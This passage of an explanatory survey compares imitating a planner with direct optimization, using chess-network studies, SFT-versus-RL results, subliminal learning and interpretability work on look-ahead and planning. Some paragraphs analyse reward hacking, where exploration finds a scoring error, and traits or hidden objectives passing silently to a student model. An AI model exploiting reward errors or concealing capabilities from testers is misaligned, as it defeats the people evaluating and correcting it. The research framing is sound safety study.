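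How much an agent can improve in this way is an open question. Lindner expected that it could become significantly better than its overseers because people are better at evaluating ideas than at producing them. He said he often recognized a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. Filan doubted that move 37 was a good example of what would be lost, since Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He thought some of the openings introduced by Go programs were better examples, because people understood them only after looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments of positions, one step at a time, and measuring how much better than the amateur it became. Lindner called it a great proposal, but his team had no plans to run the experiment.

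## Experiments comparing imitators with direct optimizers

Outside toy environments, researchers rarely have an optimal planner to copy. They use the strongest system available, such as a chess engine or an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and measure how closely a one-step learner matches it. Because these systems make mistakes, the experiments test how well imitation transfers a system's behavior. They are evidence about equivalence with a perfect optimizer only to the extent that the copied system is close to optimal.

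### Copying agents that learned by reinforcement learning

Foster and colleagues cloned reinforcement-learning agents while varying the episode length. For Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure must walk to the right by moving its joints, they trained an agent for 500,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the Atari shooting game BeamRider, they used an existing PPO agent. They removed each agent's randomness, recorded its play, and trained a new network to predict the recorded actions. The new network started from random weights but had the same design as the agent's, so it could in principle match the agent exactly.

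Episodes ranged from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled so that the source's average return was 1 at every length. On Walker2d, the gap between the clone's return and the source's was about the same at every length. On BeamRider, it was slightly smaller for longer episodes, perhaps because each one provides more training examples. Both results are consistent with the horizon-free bound for realizable problems.

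In two other tasks the gap did grow. In one, a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and the clone did worse relative to its source as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the source, which has to be a more complex network when the sequences are longer. As evidence, they found that the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, rose with sequence length. In the other task, a simple driving game, the gap and the complexity measure both rose only mildly. This pattern supports their explanation, but the evidence is a rough measure on two tasks.

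The driving game is also the only one of the four tasks where the copying began with an optimal policy. Foster and colleagues cloned that policy from 20,000 episodes to get the source, then cloned the source. On Walker2d and BeamRider the sources were good but not optimal, so a small gap shows that the clone performs about as well as its source, whose return could be well below the best possible.

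They also followed one Walker2d clone through training. Its return rose as its distribution over whole episodes came closer to the source's, measured by Hellinger distance. Its logarithmic loss on held-out demonstrations was also a good indicator of return. When they trained with squared error instead, some versions of the clone had nearly the same held-out loss but earned quite different returns. A designer who monitors only a one-step loss can therefore misjudge a clone's return if the loss is poorly chosen.

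### Chess without search

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from a far more complicated source, Stockfish, and fell further short of it. The network was rated 2895 in blitz games against people but only 2299 against other programs on Lichess, where the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data reached 2713. By the usual formula for chess ratings, a gap of 414 points means that Stockfish would score about 92% in games between the two.

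Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network's ratings against people and programs differ. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs don't. People and programs also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Finally, programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games found that most of its losses to programs could each be explained by a single blunder, so in chess one departure from the planner can lose the whole return. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) don't call networks like this one "grandmaster" because nobody has tested them in games with long time controls.

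Stockfish, which supplied the labels, wasn't optimal either. It spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including bad ones. When it could divide about the same total time, 1.5 seconds, unevenly among the moves, its rating in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament was 2935 instead of 2711. But better labels might not have produced a better network. A small network trained on labels made with ten times as long per move solved 83.3% of the test puzzles, compared with 84.0% for the original labels. At that size, the network's limits seem to have affected its performance more than Stockfish's did.

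Ruoss and colleagues also compared 9-million-parameter networks trained on three one-step targets. The cloning network predicted Stockfish's chosen move. The action-value network predicted the winning chances after each legal move and played the move with the highest prediction. The state-value network predicted the winning chances of a position and played the move that left the opponent with the lowest predicted chances. The table gives ratings relative to the cloning network.

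| Target | Puzzles solved | Same move as Stockfish | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Chosen move (cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games give the action-value network about 30 times as many examples as the other two networks. When each network had 40 million examples, the two value networks performed about equally, but cloning remained about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because a cloning label contains only one move and omits how good the others were. They suspect that training on the planner's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. With perfect training, all three targets lead to the best return, but when data are limited, the choice of target strongly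 affects performance.

The network also differed from Stockfish in style. The masters described its play as aggressive, often giving up pieces for long-term advantages, and one found it more enjoyable to play than a normal engine. In one game the network strongly favored a rook capture and evaluated Black's position as better, while Stockfish evaluated White's as better. The masters sided with Stockfish, and on the next move the network's evaluation also favored White.

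Two of the network's failures follow from its training set-up. It sees only the current position, not the earlier moves, so it can't tell when a third occurrence of a position would end the game in a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that sets a move's winning chance to 50% if it would immediately cause such a draw, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

The other failure is aimless play in won positions. Stockfish labels every forced checkmate with a 100% winning chance, whether it takes three moves or five. In one game, the network could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. Since it doesn't remember its plan, it can switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and the small chance of a mistake on each move adds up. Cloning the top-rated moves wouldn't help, because Ruoss and colleagues broke ties between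 equally rated moves arbitrarily. Their remedy was to let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network predicted a winning chance above 99% for all of them and Stockfish confirmed this.

### Further training on wins and losses

Later imitators play better. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, played against itself using search. Without search, their network rated 2374 when it picked its most probable move and 2466 when it compared predicted outcomes for all legal moves, on a scale that sets the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299. This 92-point gap is much smaller than the 250 points above. The network was trained on how much of the search went to each move, not only on which move was chosen, so the result fits the suspicion that fuller labels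 help cloning. But the networks also differ in design and in what their outcome predictions were trained on.

Miłosz and colleagues then turned this imitator into a direct optimizer by training the released network further with reinforcement learning, using the results of games it played against itself without search. They had two reasons to expect an improvement. First, the move a search prefers may not be best for a player who can't search on later moves. Second, the network had learned from games played with search, and a player without search reaches different positions.

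After about 2,000 training steps, Miłosz and colleagues' highest-rated version was 16.6 points stronger than the original network (margin of error 8.3) and scored 52% against it in 1,000 games. The highest puzzle accuracy of any version was 94.9%, up from 93.9%. The researchers ran each configuration once and warn that the best of many will look better than it is. The small gain suggests that the imitator already played about as well as brief direct optimization could make it play. It doesn't show where much longer training would lead, and the best versions were trained with a penalty for moving away from the original network.

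### Positions the training did not cover

The proof leaves open how the imitator behaves in unfamiliar states, and chess offers several ways to test this. One is Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network rated 2054 against programs in standard chess, but only 1539 in Chess960.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) studied this more systematically in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to imitate the best moves in Ruoss and colleagues' dataset. Before training, they removed all positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion (0.43% of the data), such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on these kinds of positions and on stranger ones, including boards with up to 15 white knights.

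| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra promoted pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned the rules of movement well enough to apply them almost everywhere, but its ability to pick the best move carried over much less reliably. The last column overstates this problem for starting positions, where many moves are about equally good. In the Chess960 openings, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, though few sensible moves exist there. Agreement is more informative in puzzles, where only one move is good, and there it hardly fell.

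Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network in whole games, in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It rated 115 points above the skill level 2 version in standard chess but 124 points below it in Chess960. Against players on Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were nearly equal, at 1550 and 1571. They suggest that Stockfish searches for the best move in both games, while in Chess960 people also lose the help of openings they have memorized.

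In Horde, another variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything, so the planner's objective of checkmate does not apply when the network plays Black. The network came last in the Horde tournament but still won 76 of 250 games as Black, because capturing pieces is useful under either objective. As White, where the goal was still checkmate but the network had never seen such an army, it won 31 of 250. Because these tests compare the imitator with engines that search, not with a network that learned standard chess by reinforcement learning, they show where copying fails but not whether a direct optimizer would do better on the same boards.

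The range of positions in the training data can matter more than the quality of the labels. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their starting network on puzzle solutions alone. A puzzle's solution is normally the only good move, so these labels were close to optimal. The network's puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, higher than any self-play version's. But its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original, because training only on puzzles had damaged its play in other positions.

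An older problem in imitation can occur even when the demonstrations are flawless and contain nothing unusual. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called it causal confusion in 2019, and gave the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the light can learn to brake whenever it is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 steps out of every 200. The rule "brake if the light was on at the last step" is wrong only on the step when braking starts and the step when it ends, or 1% of the time. But when the imitator drives, the light comes on only if it has already braked, so the imitator never brakes. A direct optimizer that used the same rule would crash during training and get a low return.

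### Language models and changed rules

Developers of language models use both kinds of training. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example responses one word-piece at a time, which is cloning. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own responses and is rewarded for the successful ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on tasks whose rules changed after training. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the researchers used a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, an arithmetic card game and a street-navigation task. In the card game, the face cards might all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

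Chu and colleagues found that the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to rules the model had not trained on, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning performed poorly on them. Models trained with reinforcement learning also performed better when the images changed. They still needed some supervised fine-tuning beforehand to stabilize the format of their answers.

Correct solutions to the card puzzles earn full marks under the training rule, so they are optimal demonstrations for training, but they may be wrong under the changed rule. Neither learner trained on the changed rule, so the experiment compares what each learned from the training rule, which the equivalence proof doesn't determine.

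Later studies dispute the general lesson. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems if it has suitable data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the conditions behind the original finding varied widely. Chu and colleagues, for instance, trained on examples without long worked reasoning. It also notes that many comparisons measure whether training damages existing abilities, not whether the model learns new ones that generalize. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning generalizes as well as reinforcement learning when it has enough data from an appropriate source.

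The two methods differ in their training data as well as their losses. A model in reinforcement learning trains on its own responses, while a cloned model usually trains on someone else's. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* summarizes earlier studies which found that reinforcement learning leaves a model closer to where it started, partly for this reason. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* also describes on-policy distillation, a newer method resembling DAgger, in which a student trains with an imitation loss on data from its own policy. This reduces the forgetting that ordinary supervised fine-tuning causes. If a change of data can remove most of the gap, then one-step imitation itself is probably not what made the cloned models generalize badly. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces, and it often stalls on hard problems without good demonstrations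 to start from.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An imitator's behavior in unfamiliar states can also follow its source more closely than the demonstrations would suggest. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers that never mentioned cats. A student model trained only on these sequences sometimes acquired the obsession and brought cats into its answers to ordinary questions. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model from the Qwen family.

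A short calculation shows how this could happen when the two models start from the same weights. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

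$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

To first order, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and usually moves a little towards it. The calculation covers only a single small step and assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights. When the teacher was instead given an instruction, the calculation applies only if the instruction acts like a small change to the weights.

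The effect may be narrower than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The study focused on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the cause in the GPT models is less certain.

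The teacher in these experiments wasn't an optimal policy, since continuing a list of numbers has no best answer, and a fondness for cats is far simpler than a long-term goal. The experiments therefore don't show that an imitator could pick up a planner's hidden objective in this way. They do weaken one argument for trusting imitation, that a reviewer who finds nothing objectionable in the demonstrations has checked everything the student could learn from them. The concern about hidden traits passing to the imitator is greatest when it and the planner are versions of the same model.

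### Targets, credit and exploration

A learner that clones from a fixed archive has the same targets throughout training, while a Q-learner's targets shift with its own estimates, as they did in the A-B-C world. Miłosz and colleagues' learner also had shifting targets, and to slow the shift, they computed the targets from a slowly updated average of the learner's past weights.

There is less evidence on how an imitator's abilities form during training. Mészáros and colleagues found that their chess clone first learned to move only its own pieces, then to choose legal moves on ordinary boards, and finally to do so on unfamiliar ones. They didn't train a direct optimizer for comparison, so this order can't show whether imitation and direct optimization produce different habits.

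An imitator's planner works out in advance which early moves deserve credit for a later win, and this can take a lot of computation. Labeling Ruoss and colleagues' largest dataset would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days, or more than 24 years. Miłosz and colleagues' learner assigned credit during training. It predicted its expected score before and after each move and credited the move with the difference. For example, if its expected score was 0.55 before a move and its opponent's was 0.35 afterwards, its own had risen to 0.65, so the move received a credit of 0.10. This update also covers a single step, but it accounts for long-run consequences through the predicted score, which was trained on the results of finished games.

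A direct optimizer finds strategies that nobody demonstrated, including unwanted ones, by exploring. Suppose that A has a third action, which triggers a scoring error and gives a reward of 6 immediately. A learner that picks at random in one episode out of ten will try this action about once in 30 episodes, and one try is enough for it to learn that the action gives more reward than building. An imitator whose demonstrator doesn't know about the error sees only "build" and never learns to trigger it. In Ruoss and colleagues' terms, learning from an oracle leaves little room for unknown capabilities to appear quickly.

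Imitation protects against an error in the reward only when the demonstrator is not optimal for that flawed reward, since an imitator of an optimal planner would trigger the error too. Imitation therefore offers the least protection when the imitator behaves most like a direct optimizer. To make a system safer through imitation, people need a demonstrator that is good at the intended task but doesn't exploit mistakes in its specification, such as a person who understands what the task is for.

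Reinforcement learning that starts from an imitator can inherit some of the imitator's limits, because a learner that improves by sampling its own actions gets no information about actions it never samples. Miłosz and colleagues found that their fine-tuning mostly promoted good moves that the original network had already ranked second or third. It recovered no puzzle solution that the original had given a probability below about 0.05. Without any penalty, self-play converged on a single line of opening moves, and the network became much less likely to find deep checkmates. The usual remedy is to reward randomness among all legal moves, but at high settings this lowered the network's rating by up to 576 points.

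A penalty for dropping moves that the original network considered promising worked better. A related penalty, common in training language models on human feedback, limits reward hacking by discouraging the learner from choosing actions its starting model would rarely choose. Both penalties keep the direct optimizer near its imitated starting point, so it is less likely to find brilliant or harmful strategies that the source would not use.

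### The source's skill as a ceiling

Ruoss and colleagues think a supervised learner is unlikely to do much better than its oracle. If the oracle is optimal, no learner can earn a higher return. A learner can sometimes outperform an imperfect source, however. Mészáros and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a network trained to predict moves in human games outplayed every individual player in its data.

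Averaging explains how an imitator can outperform its source. Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 60% of the time and spreads their mistakes evenly over ten others. The best move then has a probability of 0.6 and each mistake 0.04. A network that learns these frequencies and always plays the most probable move makes no mistake in that position. If it instead samples moves at these frequencies, as exact imitation requires, it plays only as well as the players do. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that most players share. An imitator can therefore outperform an imperfect source only in limited ways, unless the source itself improves.

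### Repeated imitation in AlphaZero

AlphaZero removes the ceiling by building a better source out of the learner. Its network takes a chess position and gives a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search then explores possible continuations. It visits moves more often if the network considers them probable or if they lead to positions with good predicted results, and the program plays the move with the most visits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of one of Leela's networks, describes how training uses the search. Write N(s,a) for the number of visits to move a from position s. The loss for the network's move probabilities p is

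$$-\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}\,\log p(a|s)$$

The network's loss on moves is the imitator's average loss in one state, with the search in place of the planner. If the search makes 600 visits and divides them 420, 120 and 60 among three moves, the targets are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A network that gives these moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.99, and training lowers it towards 0.80, the entropy of the targets. The loss does not pass credit from later moves back to earlier ones. Separately, the network learns to predict the final result of each game.

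After the update, the network makes better guesses, which guide the next search and make its visit counts better targets. Alternating between search and training in this way is also called expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice.

The A-B-C world shows how such a loop becomes long-horizon optimization. The search looks one step ahead and values the next state by the return the current policy earns from there. Each round, the learner copies the search's choice in every state. With γ = 0.9, suppose the learner starts by cashing in at A, slipping in B and giving up in C.

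| Round | Value of B before search | Search's choice in A | Search's choice in B | Search's choice in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | cash in (1 against 0.405) | left (5) | give up (0.5 against 0.405) |
| 2 | 5 | build (4.5 against 1) | left (5) | recover (4.5 against 0.5) |

After the first round, the learner cashes in, as a learner that maximizes only immediate reward would. But it has also learned to go left in B, so B is now worth 5, and in the second round the search selects building. The learner copies this and now has the planner's policy. Further rounds change nothing. Every update was one-step imitation of a search that looked only one step ahead, but over successive rounds the reward in B came to affect the choice in A.

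A one-step loss doesn't make training short-sighted if the learner's own results help produce its targets. This is close to Demski's comparison between Q-learning and a myopic imitator of a Q-learner. Training this way also lacks the protections of copying a fixed source. The search looks for whatever raises the predicted result, so if exploiting a scoring error scored higher than winning properly, the loop could find that exploit and train the network to use it, even though no demonstration contained it. The search is never an optimal planner, but it improves as the network does and isn't limited by an outside demonstrator's skill.

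Monroe and colleagues trained their network on a fixed set of games from a run of Leela whose strength had already leveled off. Generating games takes by far the most computation in the self-play loop, since each position typically needs hundreds of network evaluations. Their network learned by ordinary imitation and never went through the early stages of self-play. When they later used it in Leela's search, the program gained more than 100 rating points compared with using an older network, and versions of Leela with networks of this design beat Stockfish in several computer chess tournaments. An imitator that never learned from its own games can thus become part of a stronger planner, whose games could supply the targets for the next round of training.

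## Evidence from inside trained networks

Playing strength can't show whether an imitator plans when it picks a move, because programs can arrive at the same moves in different ways. Suppose a program chooses chess moves by searching, and its move in each of a finite set of positions is recorded. A second program that only looks up the recorded moves will play exactly like the first on the whole set, so no test limited to those positions can distinguish them. Testing new positions can expose the lookup program, but a longer list could have covered those positions too.

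This argument is weaker for a real network, because its size is limited. Picking one of about 30 legal moves takes about 5 bits, so a network with 109 million parameters of 16 bits each could store answers for at most about 350 million positions, even if it needed no space to record which answer belongs to which position. A single position has about 30⁶ = 729 million continuations six moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. So a strong network must compute at least some of its moves rather than look them up. But it could still use rules of thumb, which take much less space. For example, a network could learn to recognize the pattern of a knight attacking two pieces at once and play such moves without computing what happens next.

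The difference matters for safety because only a network that works out the consequences of actions could choose actions for the sake of those consequences. To find out whether a network does work them out, researchers need to look at its intermediate computations.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 109-million-parameter transformer from Leela Chess Zero. They used only the network, which processes each position once and outputs a probability for each legal move.

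This network is close to an imitator of a planner. It learned with AlphaZero's one-step loss, but from games that an earlier Leela network had played with search. Its move targets come entirely from search, although the earlier network guided that search. The network isn't a pure imitator, because the layers that choose its moves also learned to predict game results. Some of what Jenner and colleagues found could come from that second task.

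The study needed positions where rules of thumb fail. It started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. It discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is White's *follow-up*, and the question is whether the network takes it into account when choosing the knight move.

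The network processes each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model processes each word-piece, and passes information between squares in every layer. Its *activations*, the numbers it computes along the way, therefore belong to particular squares. This makes it possible to ask which squares matter by *activation patching*:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for instance with one piece added or removed.
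2. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered copy.
3. Measure how much less probable the winning move becomes. A large drop means that the square carried information the network needed.

Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, because shallow rules of thumb would mostly ignore such changes. They measured the drop in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the square where the follow-up would land, in layer 10 of 15, lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% to 37%.

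Jenner and colleagues then studied how this information moves through the network. A transformer has many *attention heads*, which copy information from one place to another. One head in this network often copied information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. Deleting that connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads connect squares in the way that particular pieces move. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from copying information from the square where the rook would land. Among puzzles with longer lines, such interventions lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. The network seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do from its new square.

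Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts a particular fact from the activations. The probe predicted the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. On its own, a probe is weak evidence of planning, because activations can contain information that the network never uses. Patching shows that the network does use it here.

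The results show that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions, but they don't show that it usually does. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives, and they don't have a full description of the algorithm.

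Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied whether a chess network considers alternative lines of play. He collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each about half its probability. Patching the landing square of the follow-up in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compares the two. He also found traces of the player's next two moves after the follow-up, though the second was barely readable. The same attention head was involved at different look-ahead distances, which suggests a reusable mechanism. Still, Cruz acknowledges that his methods can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

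The network also doesn't always act on its look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads off the move that the same network would have chosen after each layer, and reports 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer favored the winning move but the final output didn't. Patching and probing on these puzzles gave much the same signs of look-ahead as before, with somewhat smaller effects. The last layers tended to replace a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this late preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved.

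This failure comes from imperfect imitation. The search used in Leela's training gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits in these puzzles, so a perfect copy of the search would have played it. The researchers think that the positions most likely never came up in training, and that the network carried over a habit that works well in ordinary games. A network can therefore compute a solution that its behavior doesn't reveal, which is a problem for safety testing.

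It is unclear whether copying a search leads to more or less internal look-ahead than learning from rewards. Researchers have reported planning inside networks that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by reinforcement learning, so both kinds of training can apparently produce look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues may also look ahead, since it is similar in design and strength to the one they studied, but they didn't test it. That network would be a clearer example of imitation because it never trained on the results of games.

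### Preparing for later words

A chess network that receives one position at a time can learn to look ahead only if doing so improves its current prediction. A language model can also learn computations that improve its later predictions. Its loss scores each *token* (a word or part of a word) separately, but a transformer processes each token using the activations it computed for earlier ones. The loss on token 50 therefore depends on the computation at token 10, so training adjusts that computation partly to reduce the later loss.

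To see this in the mathematics, write θᵢ for the parameters as used at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The network uses the same parameters at every position, so the total gradient adds up all the contributions:

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with j = i train each position to predict the next token, and the terms with j > i train it to prepare information for later positions. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes these as two tasks that every position has to perform at once.

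These extra terms can improve the information the model stores at token 10, but unlike the steering term, they can't reward it for writing a different token there.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much models benefit from these terms. They distinguish two explanations for why activations at one token help with later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something useless for its current prediction because it will help with later ones. With *breadcrumbs*, the computation that is best for the current prediction also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained some models with all the j > i terms removed. They call this myopic training, but it is stricter than myopic training in the sense used so far, which already covers ordinary cloning because cloning scores each token only at its own step.

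The first experiment used a task in which pre-caching should help. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch, which is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right answer is x. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network can do well by computing sin(10x) in its first layer as soon as x arrives, then adding up the ten stored values in its second layer when the switch is on. The network never needs sin(10x) for the answer at x's own position.

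| Probability p that the switch is on | Chance that a stored sine goes unused | Loss, j > i terms removed | Loss, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

The table gives losses divided by p, and a network that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26. Ordinary training nearly solves the task, while the networks without the extra terms do little better than answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary networks had computed the sine in their first layer. A stored sine goes unused if the switch stays off for the next ten positions, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This is 90% at p = 0.01, so the network learned to compute the sine in advance even when it would usually go unused.

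The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 both ways. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with the extra terms removed. A version that couldn't see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93, or 94% as much, without the extra terms. At this size, breadcrumbs explain nearly all of the benefit.

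They repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that pre-caching was more important in larger models. They started these runs from models already trained in the ordinary way, because they didn't have enough data to train the larger ones from scratch. Part of the gap could therefore come from disrupting computations the models already relied on.

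The gap also depends on the text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes tiny models trained on simple children's stories. Their loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 without the extra terms, a much larger difference than in GPT-2. Simple grammatical information appeared in the models either way.

They also identify a mechanism, which they call *circuit sharing*, that Wu and colleagues hadn't analyzed. A network applies the same parameters at every position, so if a computation is useful at one position, the network tends to carry it out at others too. They tested this on a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, and predicting the next move gave the model no measurable push to track them. The model still tracked them, though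 less reliably than the squares that mattered, because pre-caching and circuit sharing both pushed it to.

Rofin and colleagues studied which internal features of Google's Gemma 2 model help a simple predictor guess the next few tokens. Features that mainly affect later tokens contributed less than features that mainly affect the current one. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. So one can often predict a model's future words from its present activations without the model having prepared for them.

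### Planning a word in advance

Planning requires more than storing information for later. A network would have to choose words now so that a particular word fits later. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a network plans only if it meets two conditions. It must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word (*forward planning*), and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that suit the future one (*backward planning*).

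Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". They tested five models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was right. They then broke the models' activations down into features that each respond to roughly one concept, and found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely in sentences the model had got right. Making them five times stronger made "an" much more likely in sentences the model had got wrong, and this worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models too. These two models seem to have the beginnings of a mechanism that works consistently only at a larger size.

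Planning over a whole line of verse appears to be harder. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". It represented the rabbit in advance, and intervening on that representation changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. The Qwen-3 models represented the sound of the coming rhyme but did little to prepare for it. Strengthening the features for a new rhyme changed the final word, and the larger models got the new rhyme right about 40% of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

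By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports both forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The studies use similar definitions but different measurements, so the disagreement may be about how much change in the earlier words should count. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) proposes distinguishing places in a network where researchers can read off the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes that rhyme.

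Hanna and Ameisen offer an explanation for the weak backward planning. A language model trained to imitate recorded text always sees the correct earlier words, whatever it would have written itself. If it wrongly predicts "a", it still sees "an" next and can go on to predict "accountant". A model optimized directly, by reinforcement learning on its own output, has to continue from its own mistake, and they suggest that this may put more pressure on it to plan. This would make the steering term a possible cause of planning ability. They didn't test this idea, which would require training two copies of the same model, one on fixed text and one on its own output.

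### What a fresh copy leaves behind

A network can compute things that its outputs don't show, and a copy trained on those outputs might or might not learn to compute them. Research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model, provides some evidence. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, report that a few steps of further training bring back capabilities that unlearning had seemed to remove. This was true even of an idealized method, in which they took a model with the capability and trained it until it acted like one that had never seen the unwanted information.

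They then trained a student from random weights to imitate a model that had gone through unlearning. The student picked up the desired behavior but not the undesired capability. As a practical compromise, they propose starting the student as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. This also made unlearning harder to reverse on a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

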